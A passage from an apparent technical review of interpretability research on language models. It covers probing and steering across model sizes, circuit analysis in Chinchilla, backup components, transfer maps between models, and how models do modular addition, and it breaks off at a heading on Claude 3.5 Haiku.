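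Billa fitted probes in Gemma-2-2B on five families of prompts, such as arithmetic and continuing a sequence. The probes were more than 93 percent accurate at every layer from 0 to 25. Billa then used differences of class means to steer the model toward a chosen answer, but steering in the early layers did nothing. On the sequence prompts, steering at the layer where the probe was most accurate raised the probability of the chosen answer by 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the layer where steering worked best.

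The 93 percent accuracy is less impressive than it sounds. The probes seem to have separated prompts with the chosen answer from all the others, and only 10 of the 433 sequence prompts had that answer. A probe that always guessed "other" would be right 98 percent of the time.

A second kind of probe gives better evidence that the information was there early. At layer 5, a small neural network picked the right token out of about 256,000 on sequence prompts 91 percent of the time, though a probe this flexible may compute part of the answer itself. Steering at that depth still had no effect.

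Billa proposes a diagnostic that predicts where steering will work. It converts the activation at a given layer straight into logits, skipping all the remaining layers. The score is the share of prompts for which the right token ranks first. The reasoning is that steering mainly helps when the added vector, converted the same way, points to the desired token. In Gemma-2-2B, the score was zero through layer 15 for all five families and rose sharply between layers 18 and 24, where steering also began to work.

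To compare concepts fairly, Billa wrote a further 25 sets of prompts with two possible answers each, such as "Europe" and "Asia". Pythia could use 23 of them, and the diagnostic changed with model size as follows:

| Pythia model | 160M | 410M | 1B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the concepts' best scores | 0.055 | 0.075 | 0.087 | 0.111 | 0.118 |
| Concepts with a best score above 0.1 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
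| Average steering effect | 0.011 | 0.038 | 0.022 | 0.030 | 0.037 |
| Correlation between score and effect | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The diagnostic would have seemed weak if tested only on the 160-million-parameter model. It became more informative up to 2.8 billion parameters and then levelled off. It is less clear whether steering itself improved with model size. Billa calls the concepts in the second row steerable, but the row counts high scores, not successful interventions, and the average effect was already as large at 410 million parameters as at 6.9 billion.

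Concepts that score near zero and hardly respond to steering also raise the correlations considerably. The correlation was only 0.50 among the nine concepts that scored above 0.1 in Pythia-2.8B, but it was still 0.84 among the 14 that did in Llama-3.1-8B.

Scores from the proxy, Qwen2.5-1.5B, predicted how well steering worked for the same concepts in the target, Llama-3.1-8B, with a correlation of 0.85. Only the ranking of concepts carried over between the models, and Billa computed new steering vectors in each. All the tests used single-token answers, so the diagnostic may work less well on behaviour that unfolds over several sentences.

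Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) also describes a feature that was active but did not affect the answer, in one of the company's own models. When asked for the colour of grass, the model activated two features that looked almost identical. Both responded to the word "green" and raised the logits of green-related tokens. Inhibiting the first changed the answer to "Red", but inhibiting the second changed nothing. The second feature turned out to concern the numerical codes that web pages use for colours. When the question was "What is the hex value of green?", inhibiting it changed the answer from the code for green to the code for blue. The negative result was therefore correct for the grass prompt but did not hold for every prompt.

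### The Chinchilla study

In 2023 nearly all circuit analysis was done on small models. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, tried it on Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, 80 layers and 64 attention heads per layer. They wanted to know how the model, once it has determined the right answer to a multiple-choice question, picks the matching letter.

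They could not begin with a smaller sibling, because the smaller models couldn't do the task. On MMLU, where guessing gives 25 percent, the three sizes scored as follows:

| Chinchilla model | Scored by letter | Scored by the text of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 25% | 27% |
| 7B | 26% | 32% |
| 70B | 68% | 65% |

The 7-billion-parameter model had some of the knowledge but couldn't use it to pick the correct answer letter. Lieberum and colleagues confirmed this with artificial questions that required no knowledge, only matching a given word fragment to one of the options. The smaller models put their probability on A, B, C and D but chose among them at random, and only the largest model did better than chance.

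The researchers first measured each component's *direct effect*, the amount its own output adds to the right letter's logit. Because the logits come from the final sum in the residual stream, the researchers could calculate all the direct effects from ordinary runs, without patching. They averaged over 128 prompts from six topics on which Chinchilla did well. Of about 5,200 components, 45 (32 attention heads and 13 MLPs) accounted for 80 percent of the positive direct effect.

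Lieberum and colleagues then patched in activations from a question with a different right answer and measured whether the model switched to the corresponding letter. Patching all 45 components together recovered most of the model's accuracy on the chosen topics. When the researchers patched components one at a time, the two with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, a difference the researchers could not fully explain. Head 18 of layer 24 had a much larger total effect than its direct effect suggested, because it collects information about the right answer's text and passes it on to other heads.

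Some of the receiving heads attend from the end of the prompt to the correct letter and raise its logit. Lieberum and colleagues called them *correct letter heads* and suspected that they use a general notion of "the Nth item in a list". They could reduce the heads' matching step to three dimensions without hurting performance on ordinary questions. They then tested their interpretation by changing the prompts. Replacing the line breaks between options with full stops or semicolons made no significant difference. When they replaced A, B, C and D with random capitals such as O, E, B and P, the simplified heads recovered only a third to a half of the loss. The heads apparently use both the position in the list and something specific to the usual letters.

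The test with options numbered 1 to 4 was inconclusive because Chinchilla did badly on them even without intervention. The early part of the circuit also remained partly a guess. Still, logit calculations, attention patterns and patching all worked on a 70-billion-parameter model, although Lieberum and colleagues called the results noisy and at times contradictory.

### What later work added

Small models can now do the multiple-choice task that only the largest Chinchilla model could do in 2023. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) report that Qwen-2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters scored 100 percent on simple multiple-choice questions whose answers are in the prompt. Lieberum and colleagues had already suggested that smaller models failed because multiple-choice questions were rare in training data, not because the task was really difficult.

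This made it possible to look for the same mechanism in small models. Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, studied models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and traced the choice of letter to between one and three middle layers, mainly to their attention. Unusual labels caused complications again, because when the options were Q, Z, R and X, an Olmo model and a Qwen model sometimes favoured A, B, C or D at first and switched to the given labels only in late layers. Wong and colleagues later found that the position of the right option can be read from a model before its letter, which fits the order of steps proposed for Chinchilla. These findings were made independently in several models, and nobody carried a result from a small model to Chinchilla, which was studied first.

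Pandey extended causal tests to 12 open-weight models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters to find out whether models that agree with a user's false belief have detected the error. Removing the direction that separates users' wrong opinions from correct ones raised agreement with false beliefs from 10.5 to 100 percent in Gemma-2-27B, and by 27 percentage points in Llama-3.3-70B. Patching the relevant heads in Llama-3.3-70B restored the clean behaviour, while patching random heads with equally large outputs had almost no effect. Tracing the connections between heads required too much computation at that size.

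Replacing the heads' outputs with their averages had a clear effect in models with up to 7 billion parameters, but not at 70 billion. Pandey attributes this to redundancy, meaning that a large model spreads the function over many components. That is plausible, since the other interventions still worked. But the effect would also weaken if these heads mattered less in the large model, and this test alone cannot distinguish the two explanations.

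Comparison with a control can produce clear results in large models. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) identified which layers an opening instruction affects in 17 models, then patched those layers and, as a control, unaffected ones. In the three largest models, patching the affected layers changed the output by more than 0.42 on the paper's measure, while patching the unaffected layers changed it by less than 0.03.

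Even a correct account of a model's internals may not help anyone predict its behaviour. In a test described on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, AI agents had to predict whether a specific change to a prompt would alter a model's behaviour. Agents with interpretability tools did no better than those without them.

### Why a true hypothesis can fail the test

The simplest reason for steering to fail is that the researcher intervened at the wrong layer. Billa built a vector from 20 prompts whose answer was "Paris" and 20 whose answer was "London", and added it to the model's activations on prompts about London. In Gemma-2-2B, steering at layer 22 of 26 made the model place Big Ben in "the heart of Paris". Steering at layer 13, the middle layer and a common default, left the text unchanged. In OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, steering likewise worked at layer 13 of 16 but not at layer 8. A test of the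 truth direction only at the middle layer could fail for the same reason.

The intervention may also be too weak. A strength that works in the proxy may not work in the target, where typical activations may be much larger. Expressing strength relative to the normal gap between the two classes, as Ahmad and colleagues did, helps with this. Some models may also counteract the steering. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a forum post, says that Llama 3.3 70B can already recover from steering, and calls for better experiments on larger models.

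Backup components are harder to deal with, because they can hide the effect of a correctly performed ablation. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) gives a toy example with an input u. The main component normally outputs u, and a backup outputs nothing. If an ablation sets the main component's output to zero, the backup outputs u instead. The total is u in both cases, so the main component appears to do nothing, even though it normally produces the whole output.

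Real backups usually make up only part of the loss. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, the Hydra work found that they restored about 70 percent of the original effect, leaving 30 percent visible. But backups can restore more. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes three heads in GPT-2 Small that support the right name in the name-tracking test. The logit for the right name leads by 2.57, and ablating all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28, or 11 percent, because eight backup heads compensate. Ablating the three heads and their backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

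Gong and colleagues find backups by ablating the main heads and then measuring which other components have become more important. This method scored 0.941 at identifying the known backups in GPT-2 Small, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method that examined only the intact model scored 0.665. As a control, they replaced the main heads in the first step with other sets of three heads at similar depths whose removal did similar damage, and the score fell to about 0.40.

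Ahmad and colleagues question whether these components are backups. They found that many of them always oppose the main signal, in proportion to its strength. Removing the main signal also removes this opposition, which makes the components look as if they are compensating for the loss. Of the 81 later components they tested, 52 opposed the signal in this way and 16 reinforced it. On either account, ablation makes the main component look less important than it is. Patching from the clean run to the altered one is a useful second test, because it can find a component that is sufficient by itself even when another could replace it.

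### Positive controls

To guard against missing a real effect, researchers can run the test on a *positive control*, a case where they already know an effect exists, and check that the test detects it. Random directions and shuffled labels guard against false positives instead.

Patching has a positive control that takes one extra run. If the clean and altered prompts have the same number of tokens, the researcher can replace the entire residual stream at one layer, at every token, with the one from the clean run. All later computation then matches the clean run, so the normalised effect must be 1. Any other result means the code is patching the wrong place or the wrong prompt.

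For steering, Billa's London and Paris vector would make a good control. The truth hypothesis could go through the following procedure in the target:

1. Build the city vector from the target's own activations and steer with it at every layer, at several strengths.
2. Confirm that the text changes from London to Paris somewhere, and that random directions of the same length don't have this effect.
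3. Run the truth test with the same code, layers, range of strengths and number of prompts.
4. Repeat the city test with weaker and weaker vectors until the effect disappears, to find the smallest effect that the set-up can detect.

If the city vector fails everywhere, the truth vector's failure is not yet evidence about the hypothesis. If the city vector works but the truth vector does not, the result counts against the hypothesis, provided the test could detect an effect of the predicted size. Even then, the result is not conclusive, because cities may be easier to steer than truth. A control more similar to truth, such as a direction for whether a review is positive, would be more convincing.

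To check that an ablation test would detect a circuit with backups, a researcher needs a model whose circuit is already known, and a city vector isn't enough. Gong and colleagues used GPT-2 Small, whose backups are documented, and Mueller and colleagues trained a model to contain a known circuit to score how well different methods found it. Both models are small, so success in them shows that a method can work, but not that it works in a target with thousands of heads. The closest equivalent in a large model is to turn a copy into a model organism and check that the test finds the planted behaviour, although a planted behaviour may be easier to find.

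## Can a probe or steering vector be moved from a small model into a large one?

A researcher who has found a direction for truth in a small model can either repeat the procedure with fresh data to build a new direction in the large model, as Billa did, or carry over the small model's vector itself. Because the two models use different coordinates, carrying over the vector requires a *transfer map*, a function that converts the small model's activations into the large model's.

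Repeating the small model's procedure on the large model shows whether the large model has a direction with the same function. Transferring the vector itself is a stricter test, because it can succeed only if the small model's direction corresponds to something in the large model.

### How a transfer map works

To fit a map, the researcher runs the same text through both models and records an activation from each at the same token. Thousands of tokens give thousands of pairs (s, t), where s comes from the proxy and t from the target. The map is usually linear plus a constant:

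t ≈ Ms + c.

Ridge regression chooses the matrix M and the constant c to make

Σ ‖t − Ms − c‖² + λ‖M‖²

as small as possible. With λ = 0 this is ordinary least squares. A larger λ keeps the entries of M small, which helps because there are so many of them. Qwen3-1.7B has activations of 2,048 numbers and Qwen3-8B has activations of 4,096, so a map between them has about 8.4 million entries. *PRISM* (2026) describes a smaller fit, which uses only the directions along which each model's activations vary most.

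The researcher also has to decide which layers to connect, and often picks layers at the same relative depth, which may not be the best choice. In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026), maps that connect each layer with several layers of the other model were much better at transferring a vector that suppresses refusals.

Suppose, for a small example, that activations had only two numbers and that three texts gave these pairs:

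| Text | Proxy activation | Target activation |
|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 4) | (6, 12) |
| B | (5, 1) | (10, 10.5) |
| C | (1, 2) | (2, 11) |

One map fits all three exactly. It doubles the first number, halves the second, and then adds the constant (0, 10).

Now take the steering vector (1, 1). Adding it to the proxy's activation for text A gives (4, 5), which the map turns into (8, 12.5). Without steering, the target's activation for A was (6, 12), so the matching steering vector in the target is the difference, (2, 0.5). The constant has cancelled out:

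M(s + v) + c − (Ms + c) = Mv.

A researcher who mapped (1, 1) as if it were an activation would get (2, 10.5), which is mostly the constant.

Probe weights have to be converted differently from a steering vector. With weights (1, 1), the proxy's probe gives A, B and C scores of 7, 6 and 3. To get the same scores from the target's activations, the researcher has to undo the map by halving the first number, and by subtracting 10 from the second and doubling the result. This gives a score of 0.5 × (first number) + 2 × (second number) − 20, so the probe's weights in the target are (0.5, 2). If the researcher used the mapped steering vector (2, 0.5) as the weights instead, B would score higher than A.

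Real maps usually have no exact inverse, because the two models' activations differ in length. The researcher instead fits a second map from the target back to the proxy, s ≈ Rt + d, and rewrites the probe's score:

w · s ≈ w · (Rt + d) = (Rᵀw) · t + w · d.

The new weights are Rᵀw. The last term shifts every score equally, so it affects the threshold but not the ranking.

If the map were a pure rotation, the two rules would give the same vector. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, found that the map is close to a rotation for one kind of vector. For each word, they computed the direction that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word, then fitted maps on 6,000 words and tested them on 300 others. Across language models, a rotation achieved 92 percent of the steering effect of an unrestricted linear map.

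### Transfer between sizes of one family

Bello, Das and colleagues proposed in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) that a map of this kind exists between any two models with the same tokenizer and training data. They reasoned that such models learn features from a common set and that each stores them in its own coordinates. To test this, they fitted maps between Gemma-2-2b and Gemma-2-9b, using ten million tokens of general text for the base models and a mixture with chat data for the chat models.

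In their clearest test, which concerned refusal, Bello and colleagues built a steering vector in one model from 128 harmless and 128 harmful requests, mapped it to the other model, and had GPT-4.1 rate the steered model's answers to harmful requests. The mapped vector worked about as well as one built in the receiving model, both from small to large and from large to small. However, the test used only 15 answers per steering strength, and they had first searched for layers where steering worked in both models.

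They also steered the 9-billion-parameter model on multiple-choice questions, once with its own vector and once with the mapped one. For most tasks, the model's preferences on individual questions were highly correlated between the two conditions. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the correlation would also be high if both vectors had little effect. With no steering, both conditions are the same model and the correlation is perfect.

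A third piece of evidence is weaker still. Bello and colleagues fitted a linear map between 16,384 sparse-autoencoder features from each model and reported a total error of about 114, but two unrelated sets of features would give about the same error. The features in these autoencoders normally have length 1, so their combined length is √16,384 = 128. Each feature of the larger model has 3,584 numbers, so a linear map fitted between unrelated sets would leave an error of about 128 × √(1 − 3,584/16,384) = 113.

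Finally, they added the constant when mapping steering vectors, which shifts every mapped vector in the same direction. How much this matters depends on the size of the constant.

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted maps between two models' activations in both directions together, with a penalty that encouraged each map to undo the other. *Model stitching* means running a text through the early layers of one model, mapping the activations into the other model, and running them through its later layers. Stitching the early layers of GPT-2 Small to the later layers of GPT-2 Medium gave a prediction loss of 3.08, almost the same as GPT-2 Small alone (3.07) and worse than GPT-2 Medium alone (2.77). Stitching Gemma-2-2b to Gemma-2-9b gave 3.28, worse than either model alone (2.52 and 2.36). The maps evidently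 preserve a good deal of information, but the stitched model gains little or nothing from the larger model's abilities.

Simple probes transferred well between two very small models. On eight classification tasks, a probe trained on Pythia-70M was about as accurate on mapped activations from Pythia-160M as a probe trained on the larger model. Steering vectors transferred less reliably. Chen and colleagues moved vectors from Gemma-2-2b to Gemma-2-9b that change the language of the response, and set their strength using the larger model's activations. The mapped vectors worked about as well as the larger model's own vectors for some languages and hardly at all for others, with better results for more common languages. Vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well.

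A map can save more computation when the thing being moved takes a lot of computation to train, as a sparse autoencoder does. An autoencoder moved from Pythia-70M to Pythia-160M was not good enough to use directly, but it was a good starting point for training. Reaching about 90 percent of explained variance took 30 to 50 percent less computation than starting from scratch, even counting the computation used to fit the map. This saving applies only if somebody has already trained the small model's autoencoder. For small autoencoders, fitting the map took more computation than it saved.

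Chen and colleagues tested which features transfer badly by having a language model rewrite sentences with the same structure but a different meaning. For example, "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". They called a feature structural if it was active on all versions, as a feature for the last comma in a list would be, and semantic otherwise. Between the two GPT-2 models, structural features transferred fairly consistently, while semantic features tended to transfer either very well or very badly. The researchers suggest that larger models use much of their extra space for more specific meanings. Truth and refusal are also semantic, so successfully transferring one such concept is weak evidence that another will transfer.

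Gemma-2-2b's activations have 2,304 dimensions and Gemma-2-9b's have 3,584, so a linear map from the smaller model can reach at most 2,304 of the larger model's dimensions. A transferred autoencoder cannot contain features that lie entirely in the remaining dimensions.

### From 1.7 billion to 235 billion parameters

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and often check it repeatedly. In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) built a direction in Qwen3-1.7B that reduces this checking, then moved it into much larger Qwen3 models.

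The direction came from a *natural language autoencoder*, a pair of models in which one turns an activation into a written explanation and the other turns the explanation back into an activation. Vitenko took one solution to a competition problem and found 35 places where the model was about to write something like "Wait" or "But". At each place, Vitenko edited the explanation so that it predicted a continued derivation instead of a doubt, then converted both versions back into activations. Vitenko scaled the difference between each pair of activations to the same length, then averaged these differences to get the steering direction. During generation, Vitenko added this direction at paragraph breaks.

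For each target, Vitenko fitted a ridge map on about 46,700 pairs of activations and connected layers at about 70 percent of the depth. The last column below shows results on 128 competition problems, and the two before it show results on 400 questions from MATH, a set of school competition problems. (In the names of the two largest models, the second number gives the parameters active for each token.)

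| Qwen3 model | Strength | Tokens saved | Accuracy change | Accuracy change, harder problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 1.00 | 30.2% | −2.1 points | −7.0 points |
| 8B | 0.75 | 31.9% | −0.1 points | −3.2 points |
| 30B-A3B | 0.75 | 30.2% | −0.6 points | −5.4 points |
| 235B-A22B | 1.50 | 35.1% | −0.8 points | −5.6 points |

The direction clearly had an effect in a model with 138 times as many parameters. The similar savings are less remarkable, because Vitenko tuned the steering strength separately for each target model. Among the strengths that reduced accuracy only slightly on practice questions, Vitenko chose the one whose saving was closest to that of the 1.7-billion-parameter model. The small accuracy losses on MATH are not very informative either, because the larger models answered at least 97.8 percent of these questions correctly without steering. The losses were greater on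 harder problems.

Random vectors sent through the same maps made the answers longer, by 6.6 percent in the 8B model. Vitenko also built a simpler direction from the difference between average activations before ordinary paragraphs and before "Wait". This direction saved 26.7 percent of tokens when built in the 8B model itself, and 22.0 percent when built in the 1.7B model and mapped. The mapped vector therefore kept about 82 percent of the effect. This comparison is the fairest measure of what the transfer lost, because both vectors were built the same way.

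Vitenko also tested whether the small model's autoencoder could explain the larger models' activations, by measuring the share of variance preserved when an activation passed through the map, into text and back. This share was 0.632 for the 1.7B model's own activations, but only 0.334 for the 8B model and 0.386 for the 30B model. Most of the loss came from the step through text, since the maps alone preserved 0.584 and 0.686.

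Even these lower figures are too high as a measure of how much the explanations reveal about the larger models. When Vitenko gave the autoencoder the *small* model's activation on the same text and mapped the result upwards, it reconstructed the larger models' activations almost as well (0.318 and 0.374). The explanations therefore mostly described the text that both models had read. Vitenko also tested places where the 1.7B model and the larger model differed in how likely they were to express doubt next. Differences between the explanations correlated only weakly with these differences (0.07 to 0.19). Comparing the activations directly along the steering direction, without any text, did better (0.38 for the 8B model and 0.17 for the 30B model).

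### Probes and steering vectors do not transfer equally well

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, moved both probes and steering vectors between Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. This tested transfer between model families rather than from small to large models. They fitted the maps on 12,800 neutral texts, then moved directions for truthfulness and sentiment between every pair of models, using the appropriate rule for each kind of vector. All steering comparisons allowed the same amount of disturbance on unrelated text.

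Mapped probes kept 81 to 91 percent of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probe. Mapped steering vectors kept 44 to 93 percent of the effect of the target model's own vector, and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 cases. However, nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive under thresholds Sadeghi and Becker set in advance. The 12 cases involve only three models, so they are not independent.

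Part of the probes' advantage over steering comes from how they are scored. The target model's own probes were nearly perfect, and near the top of the scoring scale a probe can lose much of its ability to separate the classes with little drop in score. On a scale that corrects for this, mapped probes kept 65 to 79 percent of the performance of the target's own probes and beat steering in nine cases.

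The choice of rule mattered a great deal. Probes mapped into Gemma with the rule for steering vectors performed close to chance. Vectors steered better under the steering rule than under the probe rule in all 12 cases.

Some of the loss in steering may come from the maps, which explained 48 to 70 percent of the variance on neutral text but only 13 to 47 percent on texts about truthfulness and sentiment. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, avoided this problem by moving vectors between related models of the same size, such as Qwen2.5-7B and its instruction-tuned and mathematical versions. These models have activations of the same length and come from the same base model, so the researchers copied the vectors without a map.

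The vectors had been trained by reinforcement learning to improve mathematical reasoning, and each transfer was scored by how much of this improvement survived. A score of 1 means the copied vectors helped as much as the recipient's own, and 0 means they did not help. The 14 transfers scored between −0.34 and 0.94, with a median of 0.34. Vectors from a base model worked fairly well in its instruction-tuned version (0.55 to 0.94), but vectors moved the other way scored only 0.28 to 0.38. The lowest score came from copying the mathematical model's vectors into the instruction-tuned 7B model, which made it worse at mathematics than it was with no vectors.

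A vector can therefore lose most of its benefit even when it moves between closely related models without a fitted map that could have caused the loss. But further training may have shifted the models' coordinates slightly, in which case a map might have recovered some of the benefit.

### What a successful transfer proves

A mapped vector already contains information about the target, because the researcher fitted the map to the target's activations. This matters less if the fitting texts are unrelated to the behaviour. Sadeghi and Becker used neutral sentences, and *PRISM* specifies harmless inputs only. Vitenko's fitting texts included reasoning by both models, and some of the activations were recorded at paragraph breaks, where the steering takes place. The map may therefore have learned how each model's activations look just before the model expresses doubt. Refitting it on web text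 alone would show how much the transfer depends on such examples.

A researcher can rule out simpler explanations by comparing the mapped vector with three others, which Murphy and Brostow also include among their controls:

| Control | What it means if the control works as well as the mapped vector |
|---|---|
| A random proxy vector, sent through the same map | The map makes almost any vector effective |
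| The real vector, sent through a map fitted on mismatched pairs | The match between the two models' activations is irrelevant |
| A vector built afresh in the target | The transfer lost nothing |

The researcher should tune the strength of each control as carefully as that of the mapped vector. Otherwise the mapped vector may outperform the controls only because the researcher tried more strengths for it.

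If the mapped vector beats the random and mismatched controls, the proxy's direction corresponds to a direction in the target that affects the same behaviour. The target's mechanism may still be different. Sadeghi and Becker found that sentiment vectors mapped into Gemma had almost no similarity to Gemma's own sentiment vector, or pointed slightly away from it, yet had 70 and 72 percent of its steering effect. A mapped vector can also have effects in the target that it didn't have in the proxy. Chen and colleagues took a feature that switches off an attention head in GPT-2 Small and moved it into GPT-2 Medium, where it switched off one head but also activated another.

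A vector built from scratch in the large model is especially useful when a transfer fails. If it works and the mapped vector does not, the large model has a usable direction, and the transfer failed because of the map or a real difference between the models. If neither works, the map may not be the problem.

Once a researcher has built a vector in the target model, the mapped one is often unnecessary. Computing a difference of averages takes a few hundred prompts, whereas fitting the maps described here took anywhere from 12,800 texts to ten million tokens. For a simple truth direction, repeating the original method in the target model takes less data and is probably more reliable. A map is worth fitting when the original took a lot of computation to make, as autoencoders do, or when many vectors can share the same map.

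### Closed models and other families

An outsider cannot fit a map from a small model to a closed one, because fitting requires the closed model's activations. Even with a map from somewhere else, an outsider could not add the steering vector to those activations. The company that built the model can fit the map and add the vector, but it can also repeat the original method on the large model instead of transferring the result.

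The main obstacle to transfer between open-weight models from different families is that their tokenizers split text differently. A word may be one token in one model and three in another, so there is no obvious pair of activations to match. Bello and colleagues regard this as an open problem, but researchers can work around it by choosing where to compare the models. Sadeghi and Becker matched activations at the last token of a whole text. Murphy and Brostow used only words that are single tokens in all five of the model families they studied, which left 13,369 of the 40,000 most frequent English words. They fitted a rotation on some of these words and used it to move the difference between "elephant" and "dog" from Llama-3.1-8B, which takes only text as input, into a Qwen model that also takes images. The Qwen model then output "elephant" when given a photograph of a dog.

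Model families also differ in the scale of their activations. In the layers that Sadeghi and Becker used, a typical activation had a length of about 10 in Llama, 40 in Qwen and 40,000 in Gemma. They therefore set steering strength as a fraction of the activation's length, but a fraction that suited Llama and Qwen disturbed Gemma's predictions on unrelated text about 100 times as much, so they had to make it ten times smaller for Gemma.

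## Do large language models add the way toy networks do?

Addition is one of the few computations that researchers have traced in both a toy network and a production model. They looked for the toy network's mechanism from scratch in larger models, rather than moving a vector from one model to the other.

### The toy network

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons to add two numbers modulo 113. Sums wrap around to zero at 113, much as hours wrap around on a clock. The network trained on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of these right, but it learned to solve the other pairs only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed jump *grokking*, and Nanda and colleagues set out to explain it.

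The network turns each number into an angle. To add 7 and 8 modulo 12, for example, it could give each unit 30 degrees, so that 7 becomes 210° and 8 becomes 240°. It represents each angle by its cosine and sine:

| Number | Angle | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 210° | −0.866 | −0.5 |
| 8 | 240° | −0.5 | −0.866 |

Two trigonometric identities then give the cosine and sine of the combined angle:

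cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y = 0.433 − 0.433 = 0

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y = 0.25 + 0.75 = 1

The angle with cosine 0 and sine 1 is 90°, which stands for 3. This is correct, since 15 − 12 = 3.

To choose an answer, the network scores each candidate by the cosine of the difference between its angle and the angle of the sum. The right answer, 3, scores 1, but 2 and 4 score nearly as high, at 0.87. On a second circle, where each unit is 150 degrees, 3 scores 1 again, but 2 and 4 score −0.87. When the scores from both circles are added, 3 has a total of 2 and no other number has more than 1.

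The real network used five circles. A formula built from them explained 95 percent of the variance in its logits. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits seriously hurt the network's performance, while removing everything except those five reduced the loss by 70 percent. The products in the two identities also appeared in the MLP's activations.

Even toy networks don't always add this way. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites work in which different training settings led to qualitatively different mechanisms. Nanda and colleagues cautioned that larger models use more and larger circuits, and that their own analysis took a lot of manual effort.

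### A helix in three language models

Ordinary addition never returns to zero, so a language model needs to know roughly how big a sum is as well as where it falls on a circle. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, proposed that language models represent a number a by combining a line with four circles:

helix(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)], with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

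This gives nine functions of a. C is a matrix fitted to the model's activations. On the circle with period 10, 36 and 46 are at the same point because both end in 6, but they are at different points on the line and on the circle with period 100.

Kantamneni and Tegmark analyzed how GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, represents the numbers from 0 to 360, and found that the periods 2, 5 and 10 stood out. They added a period of 100 partly because people write numbers in base 10. The signal at period 2 disappeared when they included one more number, but later tests suggested that the model does use that period.

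They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. The models got 80.5, 77.2 and 98.0 percent right. They then ran a version of activation patching, replacing the first number's activation with the helix's approximation of the clean activation. The table shows how much this raised the right answer's logit in GPT-J, at the best layer for each method.

| Patched in | Rise in logit | Share of full effect |
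|---|---|---|
| The clean activation itself | 8.34 | 100% |
| The helix | 7.21 | 86% |
| The four circles without the line | 6.83 | 82% |
| The nine directions of greatest variation | 6.13 | 74% |
| A polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 | 37% |

The helix did better than the nine directions of greatest variation, although those directions are chosen to preserve as much of the activation as possible. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no causal effect, so the shape is not flexible enough to fit anything. The helix was less complete for other tasks. When GPT-J multiplied by 1.5, the helix recovered only 66 percent of the effect, while the directions of greatest variation recovered 85 percent. The model's representation of numbers evidently has some structure that the helix misses.

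In GPT-J, a few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two numbers' helices to the last token. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. The model's mistakes fit this account fairly well. Of its wrong numerical answers, 74 percent were off by exactly 10, and two numbers that differ by 10 fall at the same point on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10.

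However, Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that turns two helices into a third. They suspect that the MLPs use the same identities as the toy network, but they only showed the MLPs' inputs and outputs. The helix for the sum also had a weaker causal effect in Llama-3.1-8B, the best of the three models at addition, than in the other two.

### Many narrow rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) gave a different explanation for some of the same models. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, and concluded that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". Each heuristic is a narrow rule implemented by one or more neurons. For example, one neuron in the smaller Llama model is active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers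 in that range. On 226 − 68, this neuron and others that implement unrelated rules together raise the logit of 158.

Nikankin and colleagues found that about 200 neurons per layer were enough for most of the model's performance. An automated procedure matched 91 percent of these neurons to at least one type of rule, although a match required an overlap of only 60 percent between the problems that activated the neuron and those the rule covered. Removing all the neurons for one type of rule lowered accuracy on the relevant problems from 95 percent by an average of 29 percentage points, and lowered it less on other problems.

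These removals cannot show which explanation is right. Setting a neuron to zero has little effect on problems where it was already near zero, so the damage would be concentrated in the same way if the neurons were parts of a clock. The explanations also overlap. A neuron that is active whenever a sum ends in 5 follows a narrow rule, and its activity also repeats with period 10. Nikankin and colleagues regard the periodic features as a real but partial view of the mechanism. In April 2026, *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* still listed heuristics and structured algorithms as competing explanations.

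A direct comparison would replace the activity of the same neurons in the same model, first with fitted waves and then with on-off rules, and check which version gets more sums right on number pairs not used in the fitting. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the fitted waves in GPT-J and got about 75 percent of the performance of the real neuron inputs. A second experiment would move the model's internal sum into a task with a different kind of answer, such as a word. Later layers should be able to convert the sum if the model first computes a general-purpose one, but not if the neurons only raise the scores of number tokens.

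### Claude 3.5 Haiku

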